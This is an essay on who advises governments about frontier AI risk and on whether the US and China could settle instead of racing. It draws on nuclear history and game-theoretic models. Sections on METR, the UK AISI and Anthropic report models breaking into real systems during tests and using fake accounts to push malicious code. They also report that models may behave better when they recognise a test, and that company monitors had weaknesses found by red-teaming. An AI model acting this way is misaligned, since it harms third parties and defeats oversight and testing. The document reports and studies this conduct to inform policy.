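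The commissioners sided with the committee by three votes to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, influential members of Congress and physicists such as Edward Teller wanted to go ahead. President Truman passed the question to his secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman, who reported to him on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to proceed. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weaker design that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb.

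The committee got a hearing because of its standing, but it did not persuade Truman. Most of its members explained why America should not want such a weapon, while Truman was mainly worried about what would happen if only the Soviet Union had one. Fermi and Rabi's pledge addressed that worry, but it appeared only in a short minority statement. The debate was also secret, so the advisers could not look for support outside the government.

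It is still unclear whether their advice would have worked. The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic bombs would have protected it even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right, in which case waiting would have been safe for the United States but would not have stopped the arms race.

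### The Conference of Experts, 1958

By 1958 radioactive fallout had turned people in many countries against nuclear testing. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban, so President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study that question before diplomats negotiated. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on July 1, with delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries. The governments chose the delegates and asked them only how to detect tests, not whether to ban them.

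After seven weeks the delegates agreed on a report describing a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. The network would have a good chance of detecting explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Underground tests were harder to identify because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes. The experts thought the network could recognise most earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. It would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate on site.

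Eisenhower responded the next day by offering to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on October 31, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. None of the three tested again until the Soviet Union broke the pause in September 1961.

But the finding about underground tests relied heavily on a single American explosion, in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests with better instruments. The new records indicated that explosions gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and that one of the main ways of telling them from earthquakes was less reliable. The network could now perform only as well on explosions of about 20 kilotons as the experts had expected it to on explosions of five. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute,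 then calculated that a country could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity.

When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected them of looking for an excuse to back out. At the end of a second meeting of experts late that year, the two sides issued separate, hostile statements. Diplomats then argued for years over how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States would not go below seven. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

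The experts did best where they had plenty of evidence and a narrow question. They went wrong when they set a precise threshold from thin evidence, and the governments had no agreed way to revise it. A joint finding about AI would probably go out of date faster, because the models it described would soon be obsolete. The two governments would have to agree beforehand how to update it, or each would suspect the other's new data. Scientists also could not settle how many inspections were enough, because that depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept.

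### Who advises on frontier AI now

Several bodies do parts of this work today:

| Body | Who chooses the advisers | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as the company's own risk staff do | Their findings, though Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
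| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | What companies agree to share, and government information | What the government allows |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | What companies agree to share, and government information | What the government allows |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A chair, Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Mainly published research | Everything |
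| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Mainly published research | A yearly report |
| Singapore Consensus | The organisers of a conference led by Singapore | Published research and contributors' own experience | Everything |

No company or government has to follow the advice of outside scientific advisers. The advisory bodies that see the most are national or chosen by the companies, while the international ones see little secret information. So far, no group has both deep access to the leading projects and the trust of the US and Chinese governments.

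### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has done the most detailed outside work, beginning with a review of Anthropic's own account of the danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it had missed such misalignment, it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also included a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

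Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. They saw the internal version of the report and nothing else. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

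This could reassure a government somewhat, but only temporarily. If models are safe mostly because they are not yet very capable, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. And if the tests might miss a rise in risk, a later finding of "low" risk would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

In November METR reported on automated AI research with far more access to Anthropic's private data than in October, when it had seen one document and published its whole review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. For a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about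 risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one reading, so its absence matters. Outsiders could check less of METR's reasoning than they could in October.

Outside reviewers also find faults that companies have missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In March and October 2026, reviewers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new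 weaknesses at both companies. These gains are solid and don't depend on agreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The terms for embedded assessors

Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded auditors, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can still remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish.

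In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, which gives OpenAI more influence over which questions they ask. An assessor confined to one system could report honestly on it and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful to a government comparing several companies. METR has already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

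### The national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and cannot stop a model's release, but it has published findings that embarrassed a company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts how the institute tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The incident also shows that outside testers can cause accidents, because the institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet. This was its usual practice at the time, and it has since stopped.

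The institute and Anthropic each investigated and published their conclusions in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested but disagreed on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might have reduced the danger, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested, which would make the tests less informative. Because the institute published its own analysis, readers can at least see that the company's explanation is in dispute.

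CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. CAISI is therefore close to the officials who can act, but it is also more likely to stay silent when a finding is inconvenient for them. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. More money would help CAISI hire people who understand the newest models, and direct access would keep its warnings from being held up in the department, but neither would make its findings credible to the Chinese government.

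Scientists can also warn Congress without going through an agency. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, briefed a Senate subcommittee on the Hugging Face break-in and similar cases (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had done its own investigation of the break-in, so the senators had a source other than OpenAI.

### International panels and dialogues

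The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common summary of the research without recommending policies. The UN panel has a similar task. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel does not cover military uses of AI. It has members from the United States and China, but US opposition makes it unlikely to arbitrate between the two countries.

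Chinese and Western scientists have also been meeting directly. At a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. A larger group met in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, thought researchers should study. The contributors wanted tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, and ways to check human oversight when AI systems do much of the overseeing. They argued that countries could share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage, at least outside commercially sensitive areas.

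This is useful groundwork, but it falls well short of what the experts achieved in Geneva. The contributors took part as individuals and described the result as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document. They agreed on what to study but didn't say how close any model was to being uncontrollable. They included staff of a Chinese state research academy and of government bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but nobody from CAISI. In 1958 the American and Soviet governments chose the experts, set the question and prepared to negotiate over the answer. Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI with a narrow question, such as which tests would show that a model can do AI research without human help.

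### Are the advisers independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies. It also shares a building with some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. He also thinks METR has too few people and, like Karpf, worries that Anthropic could simply dismiss it. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

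METR's October review makes it hard to argue that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it is less likely to need a company's money. Its dependence on companies for access is a more serious problem, because an assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, and outsiders could not easily tell if it did.

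Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for this work, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would prefer a common fund or public money, but neither exists yet. A law that guaranteed assessors access and paid them from a levy on all frontier developers would remove much of this financial dependence, but it would not prevent friendships between assessors and developers' staff.

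### What if the experts disagree?

Oppenheimer's committee was nearly unanimous, but Truman could find other distinguished physicists who disagreed with it. AI researchers disagree at least as much about the chance of losing control of AI, and have less data to settle the question. This is why the AI Futures Project no longer wants to start with a cap based on assessors' estimates of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants outside groups to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evidence, competitors could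 copy methods that work, and everyone could see which assessors did good work.

Publication would help most in giving rival governments a shared account, since neither will accept the other's word. But it would also reveal some of the methods that make American models better, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in November. Disagreement among advisers matters less for a warning, because a government can take small precautions, such as demanding more information or preparing an order to stop, without a consensus.

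### Pressure, and the freedom to ignore advice

Advisers can suffer for unwelcome advice. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government did not void the decision until 2022. An AI assessor who recommended a halt could cost a company billions of dollars and might face pressure from the company, its investors and officials who feared losing to China. Assessors with deep access are also attractive targets for spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost.

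Outside advice may have no effect, even when it is bold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. So when METR thought that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold and Anthropic did not, the company's view prevailed.

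The EU gives scientists a little more influence. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission may then investigate or restrict the model, but does not have to. Making scientists' advice binding would go further, but it would let them decide questions outside their expertise, such as how much risk to accept in order to stay ahead of China. Britain's climate law offers a middle course. Ministers can reject the emissions limits that an independent committee recommends, but they must publish their reasons. A similar rule for AI would have required Anthropic, or the government, to explain publicly why it disagreed with METR about the threshold.

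## When would rival powers prefer a settlement to a race?

The US and Chinese governments might race to develop AI even if scientists convinced them that racing was dangerous. War presents a similar puzzle. Fighting harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand to divide what is in dispute roughly as a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

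Fearon imagined two people bargaining over $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. Fearon found two convincing reasons why states might still miss such a bargain. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and it has reasons to exaggerate or hide them. Governments may also be unable to commit to a deal, because one of them will gain by breaking it later and no higher authority can enforce it. He was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some stakes can't be divided.

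Like a war, a race for advanced AI is a costly gamble that two governments could in principle avoid by agreeing to share what the winner would gain.

### What a race is worth

Suppose that A, which is ahead, and B compete for a prize worth 1. There is a 0.2 chance that the race ruins both, for example because someone loses control of an AI. If it doesn't, A wins with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the loser gets nothing. Racing costs each side 0.05. These numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. Racing is then worth:

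- to A, 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.51
- to B, 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.19

B gains from any settlement that leaves it more than 0.19, so A could get up to 0.81. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.51 and 0.81. The width of that range, 0.30, is exactly what the race would destroy on average: 0.20 through the risk of ruin and 0.10 in costs. The range therefore widens as the shared danger grows:

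| Chance of ruin | Value of racing to A | Value of racing to B | A's share in settlements both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

The two sides can settle without agreeing about the danger. If A sees no risk, it will insist on 0.65, but B will still accept that if it fears a 20% chance of ruin.

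This assumes that a settlement preserves the whole prize. A slowdown would delay some of AI's benefits, and if the delay reduced the prize by a tenth, two governments that saw no danger would gain nothing from a deal. At a 20% risk, they would still have 0.20 to share. The more progress the governments would lose by settling, the more a settlement depends on both of them taking the danger seriously.

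### When both sides expect to win

Disagreement about who would win is a bigger obstacle to a settlement. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own at 0.5. At a 20% risk of ruin, A demands at least 0.59 of the prize and B at least 0.35. These add up to 0.94, which leaves a little room for a deal. At a 10% risk, they demand at least 0.67 and 0.40, which add up to more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible.

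Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but they couldn't use this to win concessions. The Russians would have had no reason to believe unproven claims, and proof would have given away the Japanese plan.

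An unreleased model or a new training method creates the same difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a government can estimate a rival's data centre capacity from satellite images, but can't see which algorithms run inside. Showing the rival a secret model would help it catch up. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so outside monitors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Spies may narrow the disagreement, but governments can't openly bargain over everything their spies tell them.

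### Can the prize be shared?

Fearon argues that governments can usually make a stake divisible by adding money or concessions on other issues, even when it looks like a prize that one side must win outright, as superintelligence can. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Many of AI's benefits, such as income, medicines and computing power, are easy to divide, but control of the most powerful system is harder to share.

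Even if control were indivisible, both powers could prefer a lottery to a race. Suppose A and B agreed to draw lots, with a 66% chance that A would get everything. The draw would be worth 0.66 to A and 0.34 to B, much more than racing, because they would avoid the costs and the risk of ruin. But whoever lost the draw would want to race after all. For this reason, Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisible stakes are really a problem of commitment.

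### Deals that strengthen the weaker side

A settlement can fail even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose B catches up during the settlement, because A has stopped and B is copying its methods, or because A agreed to sell B chips. A's chance of winning a new race falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so B can threaten to race unless A accepts worse terms. Racing would then be worth 0.27 to A and 0.43 to B, so a new bargain would give A between 0.27 and 0.57. If they agreed on the midpoint, A would get 0.42, less than the 0.51 it expects from racing today.

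A therefore refuses the original deal, however generous its terms. The refusal leaves B worse off too, and B would promise never to renegotiate, but A has no reason to believe the promise.

Whether A gains from a deal depends partly on how far and how fast power would shift. If the two would meet halfway in any new bargain, A still gains as long as its chance of winning stays above about 51%. B could also compensate A in advance by letting it take everything that AI produces before B catches up, but that would be enough only if those early benefits made up at least 16% of the total prize. If B can catch up in months and most of AI's benefits are years away, B cannot compensate A enough in advance. Powell found the same pattern in several kinds of conflict, where bargaining can break down when power shifts far and fast, including when a concession makes the rival stronger later. Automated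 AI research would make such shifts larger and faster.

B similarly fears that if a deal keeps it in second place, A could use the time to prepare a breakout. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage over all others if it alone built superintelligence. Nobody could hold a country with that advantage to its earlier promises.

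Fearon himself doubts that AI would be so decisive. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AI that matched or surpassed humans at most tasks would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or intercept them all in flight. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion, and would have less to fear if its rival broke a promise. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still refuse a deal or attack first.

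### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed, largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could trust the other's promises. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had just a handful. On June 14 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

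Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each plan required the other side to give up its protection first. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory to inspectors and go without a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The Americans would have known how to build more even after disarming. Gromyko's plan would have ended the American monopoly first, and the United States would then have had to trust Moscow to admit inspectors. Removing the veto was meant to make the promises enforceable, but the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so Moscow saw this as submitting to its rival's friends. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's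 approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb whatever terms he was offered. But AI negotiators would face the same sequencing problem if, for example, Washington wanted inspections before it relaxed export controls and Beijing wanted the controls relaxed first. They could exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither side risked much on the other's next move. Even then, a country that gave up its chips or deleted a model would have a head start in rebuilding, because its researchers would still know what they had learned.

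### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

If the danger is great enough, the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma that many supporters of pacing describe, in which racing is always the better choice. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will help if confident that the others will. Otherwise each goes after a hare alone.

Suppose two equally strong rivals agree to stop and share the prize equally. If one secretly races on, its chance of winning is 0.9, provided the race doesn't ruin both. The risk of ruin is the same whether one side races or both, and racing still costs 0.05. One side's payoffs are then:

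| Chance of ruin | Both stop | It races, rival stops | Both race | It stops, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

At a 20% risk the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating yields 0.67 instead of 0.50. At 50% they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to stop if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 39%. Above 87.5%, a side does better to stop even if its rival races on, as Geoffrey Irving argues of the AI laboratories. That threshold would be lower if one side stopping also reduced the total danger.

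Inspection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspection let the rival notice cheating early and resume work, the cheater's chance of winning might be only 0.6. Cheating would then be worth 0.43 even at a 20% risk, which is less than keeping the agreement would be worth.

Beliefs about danger matter more here than in dividing the prize. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 50%, and neither can detect cheating, the first will want to cheat on a deal that the second would keep. The second will expect this and race too. A joint scientific assessment of the danger could therefore help even if it didn't change either government's view of who was ahead.

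### What more information does to a race

More openness can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can't agree to stop and can only decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

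Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the second column, where enmity is lower and capability varies less, making everything public is safer than letting each team know only its own strength. In a later model, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, learning a rival's capability lowers the risk if the two are far apart and raises it if they are close. The United States and China are only months apart, so publishing exact comparisons could do harm. Checking whether a rival has stopped provides a different kind of information, so neither finding counts against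 it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries. Each advance raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends the profits of both, and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of another step outweighs the gain. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

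In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever. With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes increasingly unlikely.

At some levels of trust, faster news that a rival has stopped at first makes it harder for both sides to stop. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The two can still stop together if a firm takes more than about 2.3 units of time, on average, to learn that the other has stopped. If the delay is shorter, each would rather wait for proof than stop at the agreed moment, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. The example assumes an extremely dangerous race, with a 63% chance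 of disaster in each unit of time, so its numbers are a poor guide to how much trust real governments would need.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the paper as support for "trust, but verify" in *Import AI 468*. That reading is right if verification is fast enough, but a partly built verification system could encourage each government to wait for the other.

Governments can also restart a project after stopping it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. At low risk, racing is the stable outcome. At moderate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research favours pacing. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before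 its rival responds. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else, as a government might.

### Does China want a deal because it is behind?

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal, assumes that by 2029 the United States has a significant lead in AI and an advantage in computing power that will extend that lead. In this scenario, China wants a deal because "the more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind".

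A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Beijing will see itself as losing. It says the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models and is also ahead in space launch and commercial jets, while China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, drones, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. The critic is unsure whether the American lead will last, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether China would recognise the danger even if it were. One of the scenario's authors replied that the argument would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he thought Washington would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up.

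In the model above, being behind affects the terms of a deal more than whether one is possible. At a 20% risk of ruin, the range of acceptable settlements is 0.30 wide whether A's chance of winning is 50% or 90%, but the minimum B would accept falls from 0.35 to 0.03. A deal therefore doesn't require China to be losing, but it would have to offer a strong China more. The main danger is that both governments expect to win, Washington because of its models and chips and Beijing because of its factories. The author's reply doesn't solve that problem.

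There is some evidence that Beijing isn't in the race that worries Americans most. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, not to build AI that matches humans' general abilities. Some Chinese companies are trying to build such AI, but with far less money than American companies. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing has put AI-controlled robots at the centre of its latest five-year plan and is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't need American technology.

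If Chan is right, China would give up little by accepting limits on frontier research, as long as it could keep using AI in its economy. But it would also be less afraid of losing, and so have less reason to admit inspectors or limit its supply of chips. Its aims could change quickly if automated research produced an obvious American breakthrough. China also has a reason to wait, since its bargaining position will improve if its effort to make its own chips succeeds.

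The United States has its own reasons to settle while it is ahead. It shares the danger of a race, China may steal its best models, and its lead may shrink. In the model, A gains from a fair settlement even with a 70% chance of winning. Yet President Trump has talked about AI as a contest to win, and American companies and their investors profit from the race while the whole population shares the risk. Fearon's analysis sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a conflict while others suffer the harm. A settlement that would benefit both countries could therefore fail because it would hurt the people with the most influence over the decision.

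## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither had promised to slow development, and they had published no signed bilateral agreement on AI. Most of the public evidence comes from the governments' separate statements, and some of the larger claims come from only one side.

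| Date | Measure | Who has confirmed it | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in separate accounts | One military use of AI |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in nearly identical words | Nothing |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly identical words | Nothing |
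| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Military uses of AI |

### Talks under Biden

In November 2023 both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco, and Fudan University traces the two governments' AI talks to that meeting. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and concentrated on managing risks, while China treated the talks more as a way to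 steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks.

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and both governments gave up little by making it, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It is still the most specific AI commitment that the two countries' leaders have made and both governments have confirmed.

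### The Washington summit

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks began in New York, where Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), although officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

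Bessent and He also negotiate on trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the AI talks as part of their economic consultations. Combining the two could make it easier to exchange access to chips for safety measures, but a dispute over tariffs could also delay the work on AI.

Trump publicly rejected new rules. On September 24, hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

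The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late the next day, and China published its own version on September 26. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese version still called it AI. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which would be a formal document but would cover military crises in general.

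CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

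On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because two governments can agree on guardrails without accepting rules from an international body. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had made the same distinction in September, when he welcomed dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

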